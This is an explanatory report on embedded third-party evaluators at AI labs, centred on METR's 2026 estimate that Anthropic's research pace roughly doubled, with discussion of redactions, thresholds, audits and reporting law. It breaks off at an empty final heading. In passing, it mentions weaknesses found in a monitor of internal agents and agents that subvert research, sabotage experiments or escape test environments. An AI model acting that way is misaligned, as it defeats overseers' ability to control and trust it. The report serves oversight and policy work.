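In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun to receive it. The team's six members use company equipment and internal tools in Anthropic's offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reports that Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but EconoTimes notes that the company can require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

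Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains that evaluators working inside a company can observe models during training, follow decisions about how to build and use them, and talk to employees directly. They could also ask about an odd spike in the logs the day after it happened, which a reviewer who receives a finished document months later cannot do.

OpenAI, like Anthropic, has let in outside evaluators. METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks inside OpenAI testing the system that monitors its internal agents, and found vulnerabilities in it. They didn't measure how fast research was moving.

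### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, is the most detailed outside study so far of how fast a company's models are improving. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, or roughly 28 person-weeks in total. They held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic staff. Anthropic didn't pay METR but supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse data.

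The evidence covered much more than a survey or a set of agent logs would. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's list of it:

- metrics on pre-training and on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward
- the compute used for training in each of these areas
- benchmark scores for internal models
- the company's analyses of how much AI speeds up its work
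- forecasts of a future model's metrics

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR also reviewed employee surveys and data on staffing and AI use. Because unreleased models have no launch date, METR needed the date each model became available to most Anthropic employees to place all the models on one timeline.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the access exceeded METR's expectations but that Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR did not request or receive permission to try the unreleased models, so it had to rely on Anthropic's scores for them. METR and Anthropic had also planned a check of how Anthropic divides its compute between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped it midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. As a result, METR could not help answer one of outsiders' main questions, whether safety research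 is keeping up.

### How METR estimated the pace

METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Most of the METR staff who worked on the assessment held this view. METR would not have been surprised if the pace were closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one.

The main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. An index of this type has to compare models that took different tests, some much harder than others. It does so by estimating a capability *C* for each model and a difficulty *D* for each benchmark, so that as nearly as possible:

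expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

Here *a* describes how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. If *a* is 1 and a model's capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, the model should score 50%. A model that is one unit more capable should score 73%, and a model that is three units more capable should score 95%.

METR compared how fast the index rose before and after October 2025. In its main analysis, the index rose 1.9 times as fast in the latest year as it had before, but other analysis choices give quite different ratios.

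| Basis of the estimate | Pace since October 2025 compared with the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range across alternative analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement, including redacted evidence | About 2 times |

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. It leaves out the choice of models and the assumptions behind the index, which both matter a lot. Brinsa explains that the ratio ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the assumed distribution of task difficulty.

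To see why, suppose a company releases three models a year apart, which score 50%, 73% and 95% on the same test. Under the formula above, the second model is one unit better than the first, and the third is two units better than the second, so progress was twice as fast in the second year. But if the test's tasks run evenly from easy to hard, each extra percentage point represents the same amount of progress. The gains were then 23 points in the first year and 22 in the second, so progress didn't accelerate. We can't tell from the scores alone which assumption is right. METR had far more data than this, yet most of its alternatives fitted about equally well. The range of 1.1 to 2.9 is therefore a better guide to the uncertainty than the confidence interval.

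The formula also shows why METR worries that Anthropic's benchmarks are close to saturated. When *a* is 1, a model that improves from four to five units above a benchmark's difficulty raises its score only from 98.2% to 99.3%, and a few questions with faulty answers could hide that whole gain.

METR gives two possible explanations for the lower figure of 1.4 when it includes all developers. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, in which case their scores are a poor measure of its progress.

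A single large jump in capability doesn't show that the pace of progress has changed for good. Suppose an index normally rises ten points a year. A breakthrough worth ten extra points would double that year's progress, but the next year's would fall back to ten. Mowshowitz points out that anyone who looked only at public models could argue that Anthropic made one such jump, with its Mythos model, and otherwise continued at the old rate. The newer unreleased models made a lasting change more plausible. This is probably the clearest example of something METR could learn only with inside access.

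METR acknowledges that Anthropic may have progressed unusually slowly before October 2025, which would make an ordinary pace afterwards look like an acceleration.

### How much of the acceleration came from AI

A rising index doesn't show why it rose, so METR used the rest of its evidence to compare possible causes, starting with training compute. Companies have been adding compute for years, so compute could explain faster progress only if it had also started to grow faster. METR is confident that faster compute growth was not the reason.

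Hiring is harder to rule out as a cause of the speed-up. One Anthropic researcher told METR that it was probably the biggest factor. Another said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now try far more of them. Both could be right about their own teams, and Anthropic's staff had no consensus on AI's share of the speed-up. Headcount and usage data show when hiring and AI use grew, but if both grew in the same months, timing alone can't separate their effects.

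Anthropic's staff had also answered informal polls on Slack by reacting with emoji. In October, they estimated on average that Anthropic's best internal model had increased their personal speed 12-fold. METR gave these polls very little weight.

METR concluded that factors other than AI probably played a large part in the acceleration in late 2025, but that AI accounted for most of it by October 2026. It tentatively estimates AI's share at 80%. If the pace of progress doubled, that share would mean that AI alone made progress 1.8 times as fast. If the pace rose to 1.3 times its earlier level, AI alone would have made progress 1.24 times as fast, and if it rose to 3 times, 2.6 times as fast.

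These figures describe only the *extra* help from AI. Anthropic's staff already used Claude for part of their work during the earlier period, so the speed-up compared with having no AI would be larger.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from the doubling to ask how much faster researchers must have become. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version. The argument has four steps:

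1. Better algorithms are only one source of progress, so they must have improved by more than the overall pace, perhaps 2 to 3 times as fast.
2. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally and compute hasn't grown faster, the speed-up in labour has to be the square of that number, or about 4 to 9.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner, so sustaining it takes still more labour.
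4. The researcher speed-up may therefore be about 10.

Cotra notes that this is close to the 12 in the Slack polls. The agreement is weak support, because Cotra considers much higher or lower values plausible, and people's estimates of their own speed have been unreliable before. Redwood Research's formula, which leaves out the third step, requires a speed-up of only 5.3.

People still lead the research. Bot Mutiny reports that METR found AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely by itself, but Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" that suggested it might be able to soon.

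The size of the speed-up matters because, according to Cotra, Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, if AI is plausibly the cause. Cotra reads METR's findings as showing that Anthropic has already crossed it, but someone who trusted the 1.4 figure more than the 1.9 would disagree.

### What Anthropic removed

A *redaction right* is a company's right to remove confidential information from a third party's report before publication. In this case, Anthropic could remove anything non-public, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had removed information and whether METR's findings depended significantly on that information. METR bases these rights on the risk assessment approach it set out in October 2026.

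METR could share its highest-level conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Bot Mutiny lists three kinds that METR couldn't describe publicly: key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Readers therefore learn that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop a further acceleration over the next year, but not how it examined the bottlenecks. Cotra adds that METR's reasons for attributing most of the current pace to AI are also missing.

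Earlier redactions had mattered much less. After METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, Sato said on behalf of the team that it had removed details of a checklist of assurances from OpenAI, some long extracts from the model's reasoning, and context about an interim report. None of these redactions affected METR's conclusions.

The terms of October 2026 are still an improvement on the veto that Anthropic held over the review by Jurkovic and colleagues. A company with only a redaction right can remove parts of a report but can't block it, and readers know that something is missing as long as the evaluator may point out the gaps. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) came out on the same day as the assessment and under the same terms.

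Anthropic described its redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged on X that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. Brinsa, who cites AP for these remarks, objects that Anthropic controlled the evidence, even though METR controlled its own conclusions. METR did not endorse Anthropic's reasoning, and wrote that the public must rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

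Before the assessment came out, Cotra (2026) argued more broadly in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that nobody can develop safety standards while relying on opaque judgement, because the science is young and has no settled methods for evaluators to apply. Accountants can certify a company's books without publishing every receipt because other accountants agree on the rules, but there are no such rules for deciding how much of an acceleration came from AI.

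Anthropic's reason is serious, especially for anyone who worries about AI research going too fast, because a detailed account of which methods saved the most compute could help every rival. But broad ranges, or a count of how many of the redacted measures pointed to faster progress and how many did not, would probably not help competitors much. Some evidence could also come out a year later, once it had lost most of its commercial value. Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but accepts them as necessary for getting the report, and suggests that Congress demand the full version.

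*Total research transparency would be nice* (Cotra, 2026) discusses a more radical plan by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, to let every AI researcher see anything that any other AI researcher can see. Companies could then no longer object that a report helps their rivals, who would already have the information. The plan depends on an agreement between the United States and China to regulate AI development jointly, so it doesn't help an evaluator negotiating with one company today.

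### What a reader can still check

Readers can repeat part of the benchmark analysis. The assessment includes a chart of the AECI for both released and internal models, so readers can fit different trends to the points and see how much the ratio changes. They can also compare the result with public indexes and with Epoch AI's tests for acceleration. They can't check the internal models' scores or the many company benchmarks the AECI relies on.

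If Anthropic later releases some of those models, outsiders can also test whether they are as capable as their internal scores suggested. This would work best if Anthropic released the exact version it had scored, because further training might change the results.

The 80% is much harder to check. Readers can work out what it implies for researchers' productivity, as Cotra does, and judge whether that seems plausible. But this is a weak test, since 50% would also have passed it. Even the unredacted evidence might not settle the matter, because METR reports that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that both its own and Anthropic's researchers were very unsure how to combine them.

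A second evaluator with the same access could test METR's judgement without revealing anything more to the public. Both would write down their estimates before comparing them. If one attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI and the other 30%, readers would learn how much the estimate depends on who makes it.

### Evaluators in several companies

In a plan from late 2025, METR proposed regularly assessing companies across the whole industry, each as a whole rather than model by model, and combining the results into a public estimate of the risk that people lose control of AI. According to its home page, METR has since partnered with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon to pilot such assessments. Cotra describes running a process of several months that led to a public report in May 2026.

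The November assessment covered a narrower question at one company in much more depth. A pilot with several companies can show whether a problem is common, and it gives each company less reason to fear that it alone will look bad. METR's evidence on Anthropic can't show whether research has accelerated as much at Google DeepMind or Meta. Other companies would have to supply comparable measures, and each would presumably want its own redactions.

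### Independence and funding

Under Anthropic's criteria, an independent evaluator shouldn't hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. METR comes close to meeting these criteria. It took no payment for the assessment and seeks donations for its work, but it uses free tokens from the companies it evaluates and needs their permission to see anything internal.

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic will pay Accenture, a consulting firm, to place evaluators inside Anthropic, even though Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better. The two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Anthropic also acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

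With pooled funding, several AI companies would pay into a common fund, and an independent board would choose and pay the evaluators. A company that disliked a report could no longer retaliate by ending the contract, but it could still refuse access next time. METR notes that its criticism of redactions might affect its future access to companies.

Payment is only one source of dependence. METR disclosed that a member of the assessment team had discussed a job at Anthropic and declined an offer, and that a colleague without this conflict reviewed the person's work. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's acknowledgement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that METR would fail the independence rules for accountants, that it has too few staff, and that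 Anthropic can revoke any authority it has.

The evaluators' lack of authority matters most. Embedded evaluators need the company's permission to stay, unlike the bank supervisors to whom Amodei compared them. Anthropic could drop the check on how it divides its compute, and METR could only disclose that it had. Disclosure is still useful. METR published an estimate of AI's effect on research that Anthropic can't have edited to be reassuring, and told readers where evidence was missing.

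It isn't obvious which result would suit the company. A finding that AI has doubled the pace of research could trigger stricter duties under Anthropic's safety policy, but it might also impress investors. Cotra notes that Anthropic said in its S-1, the document companies file before selling shares to the American public, that it "may imminently meet" that threshold. Results could therefore be biased in either direction.

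Even complete independence would not make up for weak methods. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports doubts about both the state of the science and the evaluators' independence. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, said that evaluators also need expertise and repeatable tests, according to EconoTimes. A completely independent evaluator with METR's data would still face the choice of assumptions behind METR's range of 1.1 to 2.9.

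### The security objection

Companies also have reason to be careful because any outside tool or person with access gives attackers another way in. A flaw in an outside supplier's time tracker, for instance, could let attackers see the screen of every researcher who runs it.

Attackers also target evaluators. METR (2026) reported in August that attackers had stolen a key that gave it access to public models in March 2026 and used up a substantial amount of its credits. In May, attackers probed METR's systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through an entry point it had exposed by mistake. METR believes nobody accessed sensitive information in either incident, but it considered both near-misses and increased its security spending. An evaluator that holds confidential files from five AI companies would be an especially attractive target.

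These risks are a good reason not to send raw logs to outsiders, but a much weaker reason to refuse measurement. As with the log classifier, the company can run the third party's software itself and release only summary tables. Its engineers can inspect the source code first, then run the program on a machine with no internet connection. A diary or a survey question about time use needs no access to the company's systems.

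Embedded evaluators can likewise work on company laptops, as METR's team does at Anthropic, so that confidential files stay inside the company. But the company may then be able to see which files they open and which employees they write to. It could guess what they will criticise, or work out who told them about a problem. An access agreement should therefore let the company use those records only to investigate a suspected security breach, and should give evaluators an unmonitored way to talk to staff.

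## Checking company figures and making reporting a duty

An evaluator inside a company can ask how the company calculated a figure. Everyone else has to rely on the published figure, which can mislead readers even when it is accurate.

### True figures that mislead

How dramatic a figure sounds can depend on the definition behind it. Anthropic reported that Claude led 26% of its research and development in August 2026. As *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) points out, the company also reported that AI at least "collaborates" on more than 90% of the work. Both numbers use Epoch AI's rating scale and differ only in how much AI has to do before the work counts. A company could quote whichever number suits its audience, but Anthropic published both, so readers can see how much the cutoff matters.

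News coverage can also change what a figure means. OpenAI reported that its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays "of effort" for every human workday. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026), in Fortune, described this as more than three days of research *output* per human day. It also described agent use priced at API rates as computing costs. OpenAI had not claimed either. Companies can make such mistakes less likely by putting the main caveat in the same sentence as the number.

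Leaving out teams can distort a figure as much as counting product builders as researchers. A company that surveys only "teams that have adopted agents" can truthfully report those teams' large gains without mentioning the gains of other teams.

Selective release is harder to spot. Suppose a company tracks ten independent indicators of how well people oversee its agents. If nothing has changed since last quarter, each indicator is equally likely to have improved or worsened by chance. At least three will have improved about 95% of the time, and the company can publish only three of those. To recognize the selection, readers would need to know about the other seven.

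### A threshold at double the pace

The temptation to make such choices grows when a figure decides what a company has to do next. The main example so far is in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Anthropic set a threshold there for automated research, and can meet it in two ways. One is to have models that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The other is "dramatic acceleration", which has two conditions:

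- Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at double the earlier rate.
- It is plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to extra staff or compute, so that the trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, a company normally triples both its training compute and the efficiency of its algorithms each year, which together are worth a ninefold increase in compute. At double the rate, a year's progress would be worth an 81-fold increase (9 × 9).

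The earlier rate also needs a definition. Anthropic compares the present pace with what it would expect without significant help from AI, and with the fastest progress it has observed without such help over at least three generations of models. Suppose an index of capability used to rise by 12 points a year on average, and by 15 a year over its best three generations. A 25-point rise in one year would be more than double the average but less than double the best rate, so it wouldn't meet the threshold.

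Crossing the threshold has consequences. If a Risk Report (Anthropic's regular public account of its models' dangers) covers such a model and its redactions prevent readers from judging the conclusions, Anthropic has to give at least one outside reviewer a nearly complete version. The company also plans to log all critical AI development and have AI search the logs for security threats and misbehaviour by staff and AI systems. If it had clear evidence that no competitor would soon have such a model, it would delay its work until it could make a strong case that it had contained the risk of catastrophe.

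Anthropic decides for itself whether it has crossed the threshold. This would be a larger problem under its older policy. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, explains that the older policy required certain protections at each level of capability and that Anthropic had committed to pausing. The company now separates its own plans from recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it can't commit to following alone. A weaker obligation gives a company less reason to skew its figures, but it also makes the threshold less useful.

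### From "not yet" to "met"

Anthropic's statements about the threshold changed quickly in the second half of 2026.

| Date | Where | Anthropic's position |
|---|---|---|
| August | Public Risk Report | AI speeds up research, "but not yet by a factor of 2" |
| August | Private version of the report | The best estimate is just below 2 and more likely too high than too low, but exceeding 2 is plausible |
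| 2 November | Amended share prospectus | The company "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 9 November | System card for Claude Mythos 5.2 | This model has not met it, though the assessment is uncertain |
| 10 November | Prospectus, amended again | The company has met it |

Even in August, Anthropic admitted that "we are less confident in this assessment", according to SiliconANGLE. METR read both the public and private versions of the report, and from the figures in the private one it calculated an acceleration of 1.97, based on one of Anthropic's leading indicators. Brinsa reports METR's view that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The Associated Press article *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) quotes METR's wider conclusion that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration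 that was occurring".

METR still agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. It thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by then, although most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

The public wording was true if the estimate was right, but nobody can measure the pace of AI progress to within 2%. If the 1.97 had come from an index that used to rise by 10 points a year and now rose by 19.7, lowering the earlier rate to 9.8 would have changed the result to 2.01. A company in this position can change the result without falsifying anything by choosing one reasonable baseline over another, perhaps without noticing why it prefers that one.

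On 6 November, Cotra argued from METR's assessment of Anthropic's pace that both conditions for dramatic acceleration already seemed to hold. This argument's weak point is METR's baseline, which may have been an unusually slow period for Anthropic. If the company progressed faster over an earlier stretch of three generations, the same evidence would put its present pace at less than double the pace of that stretch.

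Four days later Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. It based the decision on how fast it was progressing overall and on its expectations for future models, not on its observations of current ones. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that the announcement can be consistent with the system card published a day earlier, since the card covers a single model and the prospectus covers the direction of the company's research. Anthropic added that it was still assessing the data and working out the implications.

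Using forecasts makes sense because benchmark scores lag behind the research. Anthropic acknowledged in the prospectus that it had noticed a significant past acceleration only after it happened. But forecasts are even harder for outsiders to check than measurements. Anthropic didn't specify which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when, and its forecasts are among the evidence it redacted from METR's assessment.

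A better-designed trigger would make small adjustments to the estimate pointless. Suppose the company's duties began once there was a 20% chance that the true figure was above 2. With a best estimate of 1.97 and a standard error of 0.3, that chance is about 46%, and lowering the estimate to 1.90 would only reduce it to 37%. The company would have to get the estimate below about 1.75 to avoid the duties, and an auditor would be much more likely to notice a change that large. The company could still understate its uncertainty, so the auditor would need to check the standard error too.

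### Fixing the definitions in advance

The easiest check is for the company and a third party to agree on the method before anyone sees the data. They would write down what counts as an agent, a researcher and an intervention, which teams and tools the figure covers, what the baseline is, and when the company will publish. If the company later wanted to leave out a team, it would have to explain why.

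Definitions will still change as the work changes. Anthropic's policy went through five versions between 24 February and 8 July 2026. Anthropic (2026) publishes most of them with a marked-up comparison to the previous version, which makes it hard to change the wording unnoticed. For a numerical series, the company should also publish at least one figure under both the old and new definitions, as with a revised task list.

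### Recalculating figures from the logs

An auditor can test a figure by reading a random sample of sessions instead of millions of log entries. Suppose a company reports that agents completed 45% of their tasks without human help. The auditor picks 300 sessions at random, reads them on a company computer, applies the agreed definitions and finds 108 such successes, or 36%. The margin of error for a sample this size is about 5.4 percentage points, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. The company's classifier may be counting half-finished tasks as successes.

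The company shouldn't choose the sample, or know which sessions are in it until after it has reported the figure. It also shouldn't be able to edit the logs before the auditor checks them. It can prove that it hasn't by giving the auditor a *hash* of each day's log as soon as the day ends. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and changing even one character of the file changes the code. The auditor can store the codes for a year without learning anything about the research, and later check that the logs still match.

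None of this helps if some sessions were never logged. To find missing sessions, the auditor needs a second record that the company keeps for another purpose, such as the count of tokens generated by the machines that run its models. If those machines generated ten trillion tokens for internal agents in a month and the research logs account for eight trillion, a fifth of the activity is missing from the logs. It may come from teams outside research or from a tool that nobody has connected to the logs, and the company has to say which.

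Anthropic's plan to gather logs of all critical development in one place would make such audits much easier, though the plan has a different purpose. The company could also be tempted to use the data on individual staff for other purposes, so the protections described earlier would have to apply to the archive.

### Comparing logs with staff answers

Logs and surveys have different weaknesses, so a disagreement between them is a good place to look for problems. Suppose a company reports that people approved every one of the 12,000 changes its agents made last month. Each change does have a human approval in the logs, but half of the approvals came less than 40 seconds after the reviewer opened the change. In an anonymous survey, a third of researchers admit to approving code they hadn't read. The company's figure is true, but it is very weak evidence of effective oversight.

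Staff surveys and telemetry can disagree without anyone being dishonest. Staff may report large gains from AI while the number of completed experiments stays the same, either because they overestimate the gains or because the experiments have become harder. An auditor who finds such a gap should interview people on a few of the teams concerned before drawing a conclusion.

Agreement between survey answers and telemetry can also mislead. If researchers have seen a dashboard showing that AI writes 80% of the company's code, many of them will answer 80% when a survey asks about their own code. The survey should therefore take place before researchers see the dashboard.

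### Estimates from outside

Outsiders can check some totals without the company's help. They can roughly estimate headcount from job listings and professional profiles, and compute from chip purchases, data centres' electricity supply and financial accounts. A company preparing to sell shares to the public also has to publish audited accounts, and US securities law lets investors sue over materially false statements in the registration document. Anthropic's statements in its prospectus about its threshold therefore carry more legal weight than they would in a blog post.

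These estimates can expose only large errors. If a company reports that research takes up 10% of its compute and outsiders estimate 40% to 60%, the company is probably defining research in an unusual way. If it reports 45%, the estimate cannot show whether the true share is 40% or 50%. The method is far too imprecise to distinguish 1.97 from 2.

### Graded audits

Readers of an audited figure also need to know how thorough the audit was. Brundage and colleagues (2026) proposed four AI assurance levels, which Bodkin and colleagues summarise, ranging from AAL-1 (limited assurance) to AAL-4 (very high assurance). From AAL-2 upwards, auditors have deep access for months at a time. They examine the company's systems and risk management procedures, and have the authority to interview staff about how those procedures work in practice.

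For automation figures, the lowest level of assurance might mean checking that a published total matches the company's own tables. At a higher level, auditors might recalculate the total from sampled logs and look for activity missing from those logs. At the highest level, they would have to consider that someone had deliberately deceived them, for example by running agents on machines that don't appear in any inventory. Each level costs more and reveals more secrets than the one below it, so a company could reasonably get low assurance for routine usage figures and high assurance for a figure that triggers a safety duty.

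Existing certificates mostly do not verify company figures. OpenAI and Anthropic both hold certification under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, but auditors under that standard check whether management processes exist. A company could pass with excellent processes and a badly misleading estimate of how much its research has accelerated.

### Industry totals without company figures

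Some figures are too sensitive for any company to publish but would be harmless as part of a total. The simplest solution is an intermediary that every company trusts, such as an accounting firm or a statistics office. Each company sends in its figures, and the intermediary checks them for obvious mistakes and publishes the sum. The drawback is that the intermediary then holds every company's sensitive figures.

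*Secure multi-party computation*, a group of cryptographic methods, removes that drawback by letting several parties calculate a result from their combined data without showing the data to anyone. In the best-known use, the Boston Women's Workforce Council wanted to measure the gap between men's and women's pay across the city's employers, which were unwilling to hand over their payroll data. Computer scientists at Boston University built a system that split each employer's figures between the university and the council, so that neither could read them alone. In 2016, nearly 70 employers with more than 100,000 workers in total took part.

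To illustrate the splitting, suppose three AI companies want to publish how many agent-workdays their research used last month combined, in thousands, without revealing their own numbers. Each adds a random number from 0 to 999 to its true figure. If the result is 1,000 or more, it drops the thousands digit, so 1,025 becomes 25.

| Company | True figure | Random number | Masked figure |
|---|---|---|---|
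| A | 40 | 512 | 552 |
| B | 70 | 903 | 973 |
| C | 25 | 266 | 291 |

The companies send their masked figures to a university and their random numbers to a statistics office. The university can learn nothing from a masked figure of 552, because any true figure could have produced it with the right random number. The university adds up the masked figures, gets 1,816 and drops the thousands to leave 816. The statistics office does the same with the random numbers and gets 681. The difference, 135, is the true total, and no company has had to reveal its own figure of 40, 70 or 25. However, if the university and the office secretly shared their lists, they could recover all three figures.

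To publish a share, such as the part of research compute that agents use, the companies would run the same procedure twice, once for the agents' compute and once for all research compute. Averaging the companies' percentages instead would count the smallest company as much as the largest.

Cryptography can't ensure that the numbers companies submit are true. In an ordinary survey, a clerk who sees a figure a thousand times too large can phone the company, but here cryptography hides the figure from survey staff. The software can still reject impossible values, and auditors can check each company's entry at its offices before the company submits it.

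The larger problem is that so few companies do frontier research. Company A can subtract its own 40 from the total and learn that B and C used 95 between them. If C has published its figure, A can work out B's exactly. This hardly matters with 70 employers, but with five AI companies, some of which already publish similar statistics, releasing only a total may do little to protect each company's figure. It would be safer to publish only that the industry's total had roughly doubled in a year, or to wait until the figures were old.

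### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, comes closest to requiring reports on what happens inside companies. A large developer must publish a framework that explains, among other things, how it assesses and manages catastrophic risks from using its own models internally, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any such assessment every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it sets. These summaries are exempt from public records requests. Companies may redact trade secrets from published documents, but they must describe and justify the redactions as far as they can and keep the full text for five years. Fines can reach $1 million per violation.

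But the duty covers risk, not automation, so a company could tell the state that internal use of its models poses little danger without mentioning that AI had doubled the pace of its research. Anthropic's threshold doesn't automatically close this gap, because the company handles its SB 53 duties in documents separate from the *Responsible Scaling Policy*.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires large developers to publish safety frameworks. It gives them 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. Rapid reporting is useful if agents sabotage an experiment or break out of a test environment and cause serious harm. However, a steady rise in automation isn't an incident, so the reporting deadline would never apply to it.

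Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, requires an annual independent audit of large developers from 2028, which the other two state laws do not. How much the audits will reveal about automation depends on what standard the auditors use. If they check a company against its own safety framework, they will have little to test unless the framework sets a measurable threshold for AI research. That could discourage companies from adopting precise thresholds.

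Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, including those that stem from a model's development. But Article 2 excludes research, testing and development activity that takes place before a model goes on the market. A company that used an unreleased model only for its own research could therefore argue that the Act doesn't apply yet.

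The Act's code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply, is more specific. It lists the ability to automate AI research among the capabilities that signatories should consider when identifying systemic risks. Signatories also send the European Commission's AI Office a report on each model before release. The Commission can demand information from providers, evaluate their models and fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It could therefore ask for figures on automation in a particular case, but the code does not make them a standard item that can be compared across companies.

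### How statistical agencies do it

Governments have long made businesses answer questions about sensitive matters. In the United States, a company that receives the Census Bureau's survey of business research and development is legally required to answer it. The statute sets fines of up to $500 for refusing and up to $10,000 for deliberately giving a false answer. Most companies answer, even though these sums are tiny for a large company.

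The duty to answer comes with a strong promise of confidentiality. The Bureau may use the answers only for statistics and may not publish anything that identifies a company. Other agencies can't obtain them for taxation, regulation or investigation, and even the copy a company keeps in its own files is immune from legal process. A Bureau employee who leaks an answer can go to prison for five years.

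This arrangement largely removes the incentive to underreport that Anthropic's threshold creates. Reporting a factor of 2.1 to a statistics office triggers nothing, so a company has little reason to report 1.97 instead. But nobody can act on an individual company's answer, and statisticians who saw that its research was speeding up alarmingly would have to keep quiet.

A government could collect the same figures through two channels. A statistics office would gather detailed data every quarter and publish trends, while a safety regulator would receive a few audited figures that trigger duties. If the regulator's totals diverged from the statistics office's, that would suggest companies were distorting what they told the regulator. But confidentiality rules would have to permit the comparison in aggregate, and with so few companies, even aggregate comparisons might reveal too much.

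Existing surveys would need changes before they could do this job. Most are annual, their results can take a year or more to appear, and those results don't separate the handful of AI companies from thousands of other businesses. A short quarterly survey of the largest developers would work better, perhaps with questions on the share of research compute used by agents, the number of researchers and the hours people spend reviewing AI's work.

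### Who should see the figures

Chan and colleagues recommend confidential reports to governments and identify four metrics as promising candidates for them: AI's role in high-stakes decisions, incidents in which AI subverts research, the division of compute among activities, and the share of research spending that goes to compute. All four are sensitive, and a company would probably never voluntarily publish data on subversion incidents. Chan and colleagues would let only auditors or key officials see some metrics.

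OpenAI has moved further towards openness with its two public reports. Kahn reports that the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also wants companies' voluntary safety frameworks to become mandatory, with auditors, government agencies and international bodies enforcing them. If that happened, a company could use public figures on research acceleration as part of its evidence that it was keeping to its framework.

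Anthropic likewise thinks the best way to apply its recommendations for the industry is for third parties to govern all the relevant developers and judge whether their safety arguments are good enough, because a company that slows down alone may hand the lead to a less careful one. The same reasoning applies to disclosure, since a company that publishes its automation figures alone gives its rivals information and gets none back, whereas a common duty would treat all companies alike.

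Companies already collect much of the data for billing, security and planning, so the extra cost comes from sorting it by a common task list and paying for audits. That could still be a serious burden for a company with 30 employees, which is a good reason to exempt small developers. The state laws do this by applying their main duties only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

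A stronger objection is that rivals could learn from the reported figures. OpenAI's few percentages on Astra were enough to work out how it divided its computing capacity, and a detailed quarterly report would reveal far more. Confidential reporting helps only if the government can keep the data safe. An office that holds the research statistics of every leading AI company would attract foreign intelligence services, and its officials might later take jobs in the industry. Collecting fewer figures, in broad bands, would limit the damage from a leak.

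Reporting can also give officials false confidence. A minister who receives a table every quarter may assume that someone would warn them if a figure reached a dangerous level, even though nobody has decided what that level is. Publishing the figures would at least let outside researchers notice what officials have missed. The best compromise is probably to publish a few coarse figures for each company, such as how fast its models are improving and how much of the models' work people review, and to report the sensitive details in confidence.

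### Figures without limits

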